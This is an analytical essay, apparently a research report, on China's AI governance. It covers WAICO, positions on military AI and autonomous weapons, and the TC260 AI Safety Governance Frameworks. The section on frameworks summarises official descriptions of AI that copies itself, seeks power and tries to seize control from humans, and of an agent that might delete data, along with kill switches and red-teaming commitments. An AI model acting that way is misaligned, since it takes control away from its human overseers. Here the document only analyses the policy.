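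Chinese officials reply that a main channel does not have to be the only one. *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*, an article on the Chinese technology news site Pandaily, reports that they call WAICO a "useful supplement" to the UN. The agreement partly supports this, since one of WAICO's functions is to promote convergence with UN work. Western governments have also built AI bodies outside the UN, including the G7's Hiroshima process and the Global Partnership on AI, which is now part of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Developing countries had little say in either. WAICO compares well with these bodies, and with Pax Silica, in that its treaty is open to every state.

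China has supported the UN's own AI bodies more than its critics acknowledge. In resolution 79/325, of 26 August 2025, the General Assembly set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI without prescribing policy, and the dialogue is an annual meeting of governments and others. China had backed both in its Action Plan a month earlier. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, China voted in favour and the United States was one of two countries to vote against.

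Both bodies suit China, however. Neither can make binding rules, and neither deals with military AI. The dialogue also gives Beijing a large audience. At the first session, in July 2026, Chinese representatives described their country's cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality, while the Americans argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which relied on Reuters. China gave up very little by supporting the UN here, so its votes do not show whether it would accept a UN decision it disliked.

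The 2023 Initiative is more awkward for Beijing because in it China supported discussions within the UN framework about an international institution to govern AI, and WAICO did not come out of such discussions. Li Qiang proposed WAICO a month before the Assembly agreed on the panel and the dialogue, and China then negotiated the agreement with the countries willing to join. Beijing could fairly answer that Washington would have resisted a UN institution, and that neither new UN body was designed to deliver training or equipment. These are good practical reasons for going outside the UN, but China still gave up its original route without trying it first.

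António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His presence helped China because it made it harder to argue that WAICO was a rival to the UN. But he could not commit the General Assembly, which has not endorsed the organisation. He also said that every nation needs a seat at the table, which describes the UN better than it describes a body of 38 states.

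Magliveras expects WAICO's influence on the UN to depend on what it produces. No UN process is drafting a treaty on AI, so if WAICO's members agreed on binding principles, UN negotiators would find them hard to ignore. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper written before the signing, compares WAICO with 14 other AI governance bodies and instruments and concludes that AI governance is acquiring "a second center of gravity". Chinese commentators complain about the same division. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, justified China's quick ratification by arguing that AI governance was badly fragmented and that developing countries were seriously under-represented. WAICO may well improve representation, but it is harder to see how adding an organisation without the United States, the European Union, Japan or India would reduce fragmentation.

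Caster also objects to who gets to speak in WAICO. China's Action Plan endorsed a "multi-stakeholder" model, in which companies, researchers and civic groups take part alongside governments. WAICO's Council consists of states and, according to SESEC, may grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. Neither SESEC nor Magliveras describes a formal place for civic groups, so a government's critics at home would have to rely on that government to represent them. Human rights advocates found the same gap in the 2023 Initiative.

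### What China has promised and what it has delivered

China's promises have become more specific since the 2023 Initiative. The day after the WAICO signing, Xi promised AI cooperation centres with other regions, an AI-powered weather warning system, and more training on top of the courses promised in 2024. China can provide all of these without WAICO or anyone's permission.

Some help has reached its intended recipients. China held a first capacity-building workshop in Shanghai in September 2024 for participants from several dozen countries. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through such work. Member institutions of a Global AI Capacity Development Network met at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026). But these workshops and meetings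 do not show whether a ministry in Zambia or Laos can now test an AI system that it could not test before.

WAICO has delivered nothing yet, which is unsurprising given that its agreement had one ratification in early November. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, suspects that it is mostly a way to group projects China was already running with individual countries. Even if she is right, a shared organisation could reduce duplication and let small states bargain with China together instead of individually. Whether they bargain together will depend on how independent the Secretariat is, and WAICO was still settling its leadership when SESEC described it.

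The most useful thing many poorer countries have received from Chinese AI is open models, which came from companies rather than an aid programme. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to use. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that China wants to make such models the world's default. She also sees a commercial weakness, because a company can't charge much for something others can download. But this benefits users, since a country that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if it falls out with Beijing, whereas it could lose access to a service run from a foreign data centre.

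A government needs thousands of advanced chips to offer a model to millions of citizens, and American export controls have left China short of them. Where Chinese firms do build the data centres, buyers are again less free to change suppliers. Blablová expects Chinese standards to spread more through infrastructure and models than through WAICO's documents. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or, in practice, to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

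## China's position papers on military AI

WAICO and the UN's two new AI bodies deal only with civilian uses. China set out its views on military AI in a position paper in December 2021, almost two years before the Global AI Governance Initiative. The paper uses the word "hegemony", which China's main texts on civilian AI leave out, and links it to war.

### The 2021 position paper

The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) contains eight short groups of recommendations. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, submitted it in Geneva to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Xinhua (2021) reported that he called it China's first proposal on regulating military AI.

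The first concerns strategy. The ministry asks countries, "especially major countries", to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". It also asks them to prevent miscalculation, loss of trust, escalation, and damage to "global strategic balance and stability". The second concerns military policy. States may build advanced weapons for legitimate defence, but they must never use military AI "as a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony". The ministry also opposes using a lead in AI to undermine other countries' "sovereignty and territorial security". (Beijing would not apply this to Taiwan.)

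The ministry doesn't accuse any particular country, and "major countries" includes China. Li was equally general in his speech, which the South China Morning Post quoted. He said that great powers should show restraint and that China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority". Neither he nor the ministry explained when an advantage becomes absolute, so any state could seek a large lead and deny that it was seeking absolute superiority.

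Most of the other recommendations are about weapons that fail or spread. The ministry says that people must control AI weapons and be able to suspend them at any time, and that states should avoid using immature technology and limit its proliferation. In the last group of recommendations, it objects to "drawing ideological lines" and to overstretching national security. It was already making these stock complaints ten months before Washington imposed its first broad controls on AI chips.

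As a remedy, China proposes self-restraint by each state and a "universal international regime" based on broad consensus. It does not propose inspections or numerical limits, or name any weapons to ban.

### AI in the 2025 white paper

On 27 November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the country's third white paper on arms control after those of 1995 and 2005. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* identifies a new chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI as the largest change.

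The white paper is more accusatory than the 2021 paper, but mainly outside the passages on AI. Its opening chapter calls hegemonism a severe threat to the post-war order and accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority". That country is the United States, since the paper also criticises it for leaving two missile treaties and building the Golden Dome missile defence system. The paper then lists AI among several developments that are "reshaping the traditional strategic offense-defense dynamic".

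The section on military AI comes much later and does not mention hegemony, superiority or "a certain country". It calls for military AI to support strategic stability and trust between countries, and to "prevent arms races". It states that humans must control weapons "to prevent unauthorized actions". It also states that people, not weapons, should decide the outcome of a war, an idea Mao Zedong put forward in 1938.

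### How a lead in AI could end in war

Chinese officials list these dangers without explaining how one leads to another. The standard theory of nuclear deterrence supplies the missing steps.

A state deters a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back. China depends heavily on its weapons surviving because it promises never to use nuclear weapons first and has far fewer of them than the United States. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimated in 2025 that China had about 600 warheads and the American military about 3,700. China protects part of its force by moving missiles on trucks and submarines.

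AI could make those missiles easier to find by searching satellite images and other sensor data much faster than human analysts. It could also help missile defences track incoming warheads. Suppose a state has 100 missiles, and an attacker can destroy 60 on the ground and shoot down a fifth of the rest. Thirty-two would still get through, which is enough to deter almost anyone. If better tracking lets the attacker destroy 95 and shoot down three of the remaining five, only two get through. In this invented example, the two improvements together remove a deterrent that either alone would only weaken.

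The stronger state could then exercise hegemony in the Chinese sense of the word, making demands that the weaker one would not dare to refuse, perhaps without ever using force.

The weaker state would probably try to avoid that position. It could build more missiles, which its rival would try to match or find, starting an arms race. It could also prepare to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, before it lost its missiles, but its leaders would then have only minutes to detect a false alarm. Its rival could miscalculate too. If it overestimates its AI, it may attack believing it can find every missile. War could therefore break out before either state had a decisive lead.

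### Does the wording support this reading?

The 2021 paper comes closer to treating hegemony as a physical catastrophe than any other Chinese text discussed so far. In it, the ministry connects the pursuit of absolute advantage with escalation, names war and hegemony together as things that military AI must not serve, and warns of "serious harms or even disasters" for mankind.

But the ministry attributes the disasters to military AI in general, including weapons that malfunction or that terrorists acquire. It also treats war and hegemony as separate abuses, writing "start a war *or* pursue hegemony", and it never claims that one country's dominance would itself be the disaster. On the most natural reading, the physical danger comes from the contest for dominance. China could contribute to that danger as much as the United States, even if it never intended to dominate anyone.

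The white paper supports the reading less directly. It accuses Washington of seeking superiority and says that AI is upsetting the strategic balance, but it does not explicitly connect the two.

### Which autonomous weapons would China ban?

China has been most specific about lethal autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed under the CCW for more than a decade. In its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), it proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

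- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggested a legal ban on weapons with all five characteristics. The ban would add very little, because few armed forces would want such a weapon and the laws of war already prohibit weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target.

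China's proposed ban is so narrow that it would not cover the Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s. The Harpy has only three of the five characteristics a weapon must have to be banned. It can kill, it searches for enemy radar and dives into it without further orders after launch, and the operator could not call back the original version. But it attacks radars rather than anything it meets, and it does not learn. The Harpy would not count as acceptable either, because China defines acceptable weapons as "always under human control". The paper does not explain how to treat weapons that fit neither category.

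In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako thinks Beijing would allow them with some "appropriate" human involvement. He argues that the five-part test excludes many of the systems China is developing, and finds that China had not changed the test by the end of the 2025 talks.

The expert group that conducts the talks uses a broader description. In its *Rolling text* (2025), an autonomous weapon is one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention, which would include the Harpy. The two are not direct alternatives, because this description determines which weapons an agreement would cover, while China's five characteristics determine which it would forbid. But China has also tried to limit the coverage. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report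 that it joined Israel, Russia and the United States in insisting on the word "lethal", which most states wanted to drop because it could exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property.

China says it supports a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe", which Mako takes to mean after states agree on definitions and scope. It also wants the talks to stay in the CCW, which China's *Working paper* (2025) calls the "most appropriate forum". The CCW decides by consensus, so China can block any definition it dislikes and then cite the lack of agreement as a reason to wait.

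China did not have to do so in November 2026, when the CCW's review conference considered a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the draft still proposed at about two in the morning to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, it proposed only to "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions had been removed. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts now have two more years and that states will decide afterwards whether the result is binding. Both accounts blame Russia and the United States.

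American and Russian diplomats had already weakened the experts' draft in September. They removed requirements for AI weapons to be predictable and reliable, and for people to review targets chosen by AI, according to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Washington Post and others. China had recommended similar requirements in 2021. Beijing can fairly criticize the United States for removing them, but the same criticism applies to Russia, China's closest major partner.

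### Summits and UN votes

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce non-binding declarations. China endorsed only the first. Its choices there and at the UN compare with American ones as follows:

| Date | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM "Call to Action", The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
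| September 2024 | REAIM "Blueprint for Action", Seoul | Declined | Endorsed |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons (164 in favour, 6 against, 7 abstentions) | Abstained | Against |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on military AI (167 in favour, 5 against, 5 abstentions) | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| February 2026 | REAIM "Pathways to Action", A Coruña | Declined | Declined |

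China was therefore less obstructive than the United States at the UN in 2025, but more reluctant in Seoul. It may have declined in Seoul because of a clause on human control of nuclear weapons. That cannot explain its refusal in A Coruña, because the 2026 text left the subject out, as RSIS, a Singapore research school, notes in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Only 40 of the 85 states attending had endorsed that text when RSIS published its analysis. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that tension between Washington and its European allies made some governments hesitate. China's preference for rules made at the UN may also have played a part, since the white paper rejects codes that "country blocs" write for everyone else.

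### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The Seoul text called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as Fortune (2024) reported, but China refused to sign it. Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Xi and Biden met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) notes that China had never said this before.

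The Lima statement's narrower wording may have made it easier for China to agree. It covers only the final decision, whereas "all actions" could include detecting an attack, choosing targets and advising leaders. Under the Lima wording, a president could still have minutes to approve a launch that one AI system had recommended using data sorted by another. China may also have preferred an understanding between two equals to a declaration from a summit that American allies had organised.

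The Lima statement has no means of verification, and neither side was giving up a known plan to let AI control nuclear weapons. Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan said that nobody had feared an imminent handover and called human control "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

China has since done little to build on the Lima statement. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state, including China, voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risk. The 2025 white paper lists China's nuclear commitments at length, including a 1998 declaration with Washington on not targeting each other, but omits the Lima statement.

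### What the Chinese military is building

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), openly plan to use AI. The government's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. In his report to the 2022 Party Congress, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". A congress report far outranks a foreign ministry position paper, so Xi's instruction to build these weapons carries more weight within the Chinese system than the ministry's appeal for restraint.

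Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 AI equipment contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The contracts covered autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, electronic warfare and target recognition. In 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records and found Chinese military units and companies adopting models from DeepSeek. The state arms maker Norinco had presented a vehicle that used DeepSeek to perform combat support tasks autonomously. At a parade in Beijing that September, the PLA displayed combat drones designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft, as well as robotic ground vehicles and large underwater drones.

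Contracts and parades show that China is making a broad effort to gain military advantage from AI, as is the United States. They don't show how well the systems work, how much freedom commanders would give them in a war, or that the PLA is building a weapon that meets all five of China's criteria for a ban. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set out to accelerate American "military AI dominance", a phrase that gives Beijing's complaint about absolute advantage a factual basis.

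### China's answer to the charge of inconsistency

Beijing says it objects to seeking supremacy and starting wars, not to having AI weapons. Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* quotes a defence ministry spokesman, Wu Qian, who opposed using an AI advantage against other countries' sovereignty but did not object to the advantage itself. Wu also said that weapons must always remain under human control.

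The white paper contains the fullest version of this defence. In it, China says that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" but "advances its military intelligence", which here means building AI into the armed forces. China says it does this according to its security needs and "global military revolution trends", under a defence policy that is "defensive in nature". It also says that a stronger Chinese military always strengthens the forces of peace.

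The distinction is consistent with the Chinese concept of hegemony, which is a criticism of coercion rather than strength. Most governments say something similar about their own armies. But other countries cannot verify China's intentions, and Mako notes that China, like other major powers, reveals very little about how it reviews new weapons for compliance with the laws of war. Its neighbours therefore have to judge by what it builds, even though the same drone can defend a coast or support an invasion.

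The reference to global trends also weakens the denial, because those trends consist largely of what other militaries, especially the American one, are buying. A country that arms to keep up with them is taking part in an arms race, even if it does not want to win.

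## China's AI safety frameworks and the risk of losing control

China's diplomats write about AI mostly for other governments, and they risk little by complaining about American dominance. The country's technical agencies, which write mostly for Chinese companies and regulators, have given more attention to the danger of AI escaping human control in each of three yearly versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework, China's main technical guidance on AI risk. They would have little reason to discuss this danger if Beijing feared hegemony but not AI itself. But the first version also lists foreign export restrictions as an AI safety risk, four pages before it warns that AI might try to seize control from humans.

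### Who writes the frameworks

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) drafts China's cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) came out on 9 September 2024, with the stated aim of putting the Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, after China's computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, convened specialists to write it. Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the acknowledgements include leading laboratories and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei.

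The third version is from 14 September 2026. The China Daily opinion article *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits it to "the Chinese government", but Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) more precisely names TC260, a standards committee, as the issuer. TC260 ranks far below the State Council, and its frameworks have no legal force.

Sheehan and Singer think the frameworks are mainly for readers in China. TC260 released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, and it had already used version 1.0 to plan Chinese standards. It also publishes an official English translation of each version, so foreigners are part of the audience. But a warning to Chinese engineers about losing control of AI is better evidence of real concern than the same warning in a speech to diplomats.

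| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of risks | Those inherent in AI; those from its use | Adds wider effects on society and the environment | Same three groups |
| Loss of control | Last of 26 listed risks | Preventing it becomes a governing principle | Principle kept; preface discusses self-improving AI |
| Other changes | | Five grades of risk; advice for each stage of a system's life | Appendix on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves |

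The new group in version 2.0 includes lost jobs and data centres' electricity use, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

### Export restrictions as an AI safety risk

Version 1.0 discusses export restrictions in section 3.1.3, "Risks from AI systems", under item (c), "Risks of supply chain security". TC260 first notes that the AI industry relies on a highly globalised supply chain. It then warns that "certain countries" could hold back development and "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain" through "unilateral coercive measures, such as technology barriers and export restrictions". It sees "significant risks of supply disruptions for chips, software, and tools".

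The 2023 Initiative's equality clause makes the same complaint, but here it appears in a list of technical hazards. The English version also keeps the word "maliciously", which the Initiative's translators left out.

TC260 proposes two remedies. In section 4.1.3(d), it tells developers to consider the security of their supplies of chips, software, tools and data, and to fix flaws in them promptly. The more ambitious remedy, in section 5.5, is for China to share knowledge, release AI technology as open source, develop chips and software jointly with others, and diversify its suppliers. Unlike the commerce ministry, TC260 does not ask Washington to lift its controls, which would be pointless in guidance for Chinese companies.

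The entry does not fit TC260's own definition of AI safety risks, which it says come from technical flaws or from the misuse, abuse and malicious use of AI. Washington's refusal to license a chip involves none of these. TC260 could reasonably defend listing supply failures, since *anquan* means security as well as safety, and a hospital has a safety problem if its foreign supplier stops sending software updates. But TC260 also objects to "development obstacles", which are obstacles to building AI rather than dangers that AI creates.

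TC260 does not object to export controls in general. It tells companies that supply AI models and algorithms abroad to comply with "export control requirements" (section 4.1.2(f)). China has had such requirements for some content recommendation algorithms since 2020. TC260 also wants better tracing of who uses AI systems and for what, to prevent their use in making weapons of mass destruction. American officials give similar reasons for requiring licences to export chips.

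This is the only one of the 26 entries that blames other states. Another, on "cognitive warfare", covers the use of AI to interfere in a country's affairs and threaten its sovereignty, but does not specify who might do so. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* includes supply chain security among the governance measures in version 2.0, so TC260 was still addressing the subject a year later. Concern about foreign domination is therefore a small part of China's technical guidance.

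### Weapons knowledge and cyberattacks

TC260 warns in version 1.0 that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends keeping sensitive data about these weapons out of training, removing functions that people might abuse, and tracing how customers use a system.

TC260 explains the danger more fully in version 2.0. Developers train models on very broad data, which may include basic knowledge about such weapons. Some systems also look up documents while composing an answer (retrieval-augmented generation). *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes TC260's warning that extremists or terrorists could exploit these abilities and so undermine "existing control regimes". Sheehan and Singer say this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably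 takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses.

One proposed countermeasure is to exclude sensitive data from training. This would limit what a model learns in training, but it would not stop the model from retrieving the same information later. A developer would also have to control what the system can retrieve and what it will answer.

Version 1.0 has a similar gap on cyberattacks. TC260 warns that AI can find weaknesses in software, crack passwords, and write malicious code and phishing emails. A table at the end matches every risk with countermeasures, but for cyberattacks it lists only a mechanism to prevent outsiders from tampering with a model. That mechanism would not stop someone from using an intact model to attack others. A separate entry on cyber weapons has more relevant countermeasures, which are to limit the service and trace its use.

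The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes a leap in the automation, scale and intelligence of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The committee expects this to reshape the balance between attackers and defenders.

### AI that escapes control

TC260 uses "loss of control" in several senses. In version 1.0 of its framework, it can mean that an AI system in transport or medicine fails because of improper use or an outside attack. In version 2.0, it can mean the spread of dangerous weapons knowledge. Both are separate from AI itself escaping human control.

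In section 3.2.4(c) of version 1.0 of its framework, "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", TC260 describes AI that acquires outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and attempts to "seize control from humans". TC260 classes this as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and changing views on employment and fertility. The only technical countermeasure listed for it is that AI systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. This would not cover an experimental model that escaped from a laboratory before those sectors had adopted it.

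Supply disruption, by contrast, has its own governance measure. This is probably because Washington was already restricting chips and Chinese companies knew roughly how to handle a shortage, whereas nobody knew how to control an AI system far more capable than any that existed. A reader in 2024 could have concluded instead that TC260 took an embargo more seriously than an AI takeover, but the first explanation is simpler.

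A year later, TC260 gave loss of control much more prominence in Version 2.0, which has a new governing principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. According to Jiang, TC260 now says that a sudden leap in AI's intelligence "cannot be excluded" and could lead to AI "vying with humanity for control". In an appendix, TC260 calls for human control at critical stages, so that people make the final decision. For extreme situations, it suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", which would let operators cut off a dangerous system quickly.

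Such switches would be useful against a system that malfunctions in one place, but much less so in TC260's own worst case, because switching off the original system would not stop copies running elsewhere. To prevent that case, developers would need to detect the behaviour in testing, before the system could copy itself.

Jiang cites two Chinese specialists who thought the revision significant. Wang Yingchun, of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called it a "major leap" and said that its aims included the long-term survival of humanity. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it brought existential risks into policy considerations. Both men were explaining the framework to the public and had little reason to criticise it. But the Cyberspace Administration published Wang's commentary on its website, so the regulator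 probably does not consider human extinction a foreign distraction.

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI models have begun to show a self-accelerating tendency, in which they learn, optimise and improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) over whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control.

### The Bletchley Declaration and the 2025 white paper

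Before TC260 wrote its first framework, the Chinese government had already accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe. On 1 November 2023, China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, and listed "unintended issues of control" among the possible causes. In the Initiative two weeks earlier, China had asked for AI to remain under human control but had not described what might happen otherwise.

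The declaration had to satisfy 28 governments, so it shows what China was willing to sign rather than what it would have written alone. It imposed no duties. In Seoul the next May, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks. China attended the meeting but did not sign.

In 2025 the subject appeared in Chinese documents of higher rank than TC260's. A national emergency plan released that February listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). In April, Xi told the Politburo that China needed systems for monitoring AI, giving early warning of risks and responding to emergencies.

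The State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*, in May. For AI and other emerging technologies, the government said it aimed for "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response". These aims describe how officials should work without specifying a danger, so they could apply to a leak of personal data as well as to a system that had escaped control.

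Zhang and colleagues take the emergency plan as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. The comparison with earthquakes supports this reading, but the same list also includes network data security, so an AI "security" incident could be quite ordinary. Version 2.0 of the framework is better evidence because TC260 describes the catastrophe directly in it.

### What binds developers

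China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, but most of them concern what AI systems tell the public. The main measures that could bear on frontier risks are these:

| Date | Measure | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI | Binding | Registration and a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion |
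| April 2025 | Standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended | 31 kinds of risk, including harmful content, discrimination and unreliable service |
| September 2025 | Emergency response guidelines | Guidance | Four levels of incident; constant monitoring of what goes into and out of a model |
| October 2025 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding | Monitoring, assessment and oversight of AI risks |
| July 2026 | Measures on human-like AI services | Binding | AI that imitates human interaction |
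| July 2026 | Standard on the security of AI agents | Mandatory once adopted | Drafting approved |

To pass the assessment under the 2023 measures, a company must show, among other things, that its model upholds core socialist values. The measures apply to services for the public, so they do not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. This is a large gap if the danger is an AI system that escapes control, because a developer's most capable model may run internally for months before release.

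The 2025 standard is officially only recommended, but it is hard for companies to ignore because it gives more detailed criteria for the same assessment. The amended Cybersecurity Law directs the state to strengthen its monitoring and oversight of AI risks, but it does not set a test that frontier models must pass.

Both July 2026 entries come from 网信产业动态周报, a weekly bulletin on China's technology industry. The bulletin describes the planned agent standard as the world's first mandatory national standard of its kind, and reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised on 31 July to speed up work on a general AI law. Either the standard or the law could impose duties concerning loss of control, but developers did not yet have to comply with either.

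Experts disagree about how much practical force TC260's guidance has. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States has done with comparable guidance. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed. Some of those standards, covering labels for AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

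Geopolitechs describes the frameworks as a "toolbox" and a substitute for binding rules, which it says the Cyberspace Administration has become cautious about issuing. It says the agency uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence. Zhang and colleagues accept that China's existing requirements are a useful foundation, but find that they mostly address content and ordinary security. They want regulators to make frontier developers test for catastrophic risks and decide in advance what to do if a model becomes too dangerous. California has required large developers to publish and follow such a plan since January 2026.

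Sheehan and Singer are right about the speed, but their best example is labelling, which helps the government to control information. Geopolitechs' description better fits the record on loss of control. Version 1.0 already recommended that officials register AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities reach "a certain threshold", and require protection throughout the systems' life cycle. TC260 did not specify the threshold, and none of the binding measures in the table sets one.

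Chinese regulators can act quickly without a new law, as they did early in 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments. CNCERT warned that the agent might misinterpret instructions and delete emails or core production data, and central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. This is stronger evidence of concern about AI risk than a warning to others, because the regulators gave up some convenience in their own offices. But their stated reason was data security, and deleting the wrong emails is far less serious than an AI seizing power.

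### What Chinese laboratories test and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The alliance presented a revised version in July 2025, and five more companies signed. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that the revision added the prevention of risks from frontier AI, and that a government-affiliated research institute would follow up with disclosure and testing.

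The companies have disclosed much less than these promises suggest. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, that found only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish the results.

An unpublished test can help the company that ran it but cannot reassure anyone else. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other developers did no testing or did not publish the results. For dangers such as self-replication, this matters outside China too, because Chinese companies cannot recall their open models if a later test finds a problem.

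Failure to disclose is common in other countries too. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 20 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. None of the three Chinese signatories that Zhang and colleagues examined (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI) had done so. Several of the other signatories hadn't either, and eight of the 20 had broken the promise altogether. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Chinese developers' failure to keep voluntary promises is therefore poor evidence that they are especially indifferent to losing control of AI.

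In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed a plan with "yellow lines", at which a developer should add protections, and "red lines", at which it might have to stop development or withhold a model from the public. The plan covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. It is specific enough for a regulator to adopt, but companies don't have to follow it.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is responsible for following up on the industry commitments, has also tested models itself. In November 2025 it reported on 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen team and found two to be high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without technical training could get a model to produce complete attack code. This capability test shows that state-affiliated researchers can examine frontier risks when asked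 to.

### Does Beijing rank the two dangers?

No official document appears to rank loss of control against domination by a foreign power. In version 1.0, TC260 lists both without comparing them. Version 2.0 grades risks from low to "extremely serious" based on how intelligent an AI system is, how people use it and on what scale. Officials could use those factors to grade a dangerous model, but not an American export ban. Sheehan and Singer accordingly treat the party's priorities among version 2.0's nearly 30 risks as an open question.

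China's binding AI rules suggest that its first priority is instead political control. Sheehan and Singer find that the main reason for the rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content, ahead of privacy, discrimination and jobs. This fits the concept of national security that Xi has promoted since 2014 and that the government explains in its May 2025 white paper. In that concept, political security, which above all means keeping the party in power, is fundamental, and neither a foreign AI monopoly nor loss of control over AI has the same standing.

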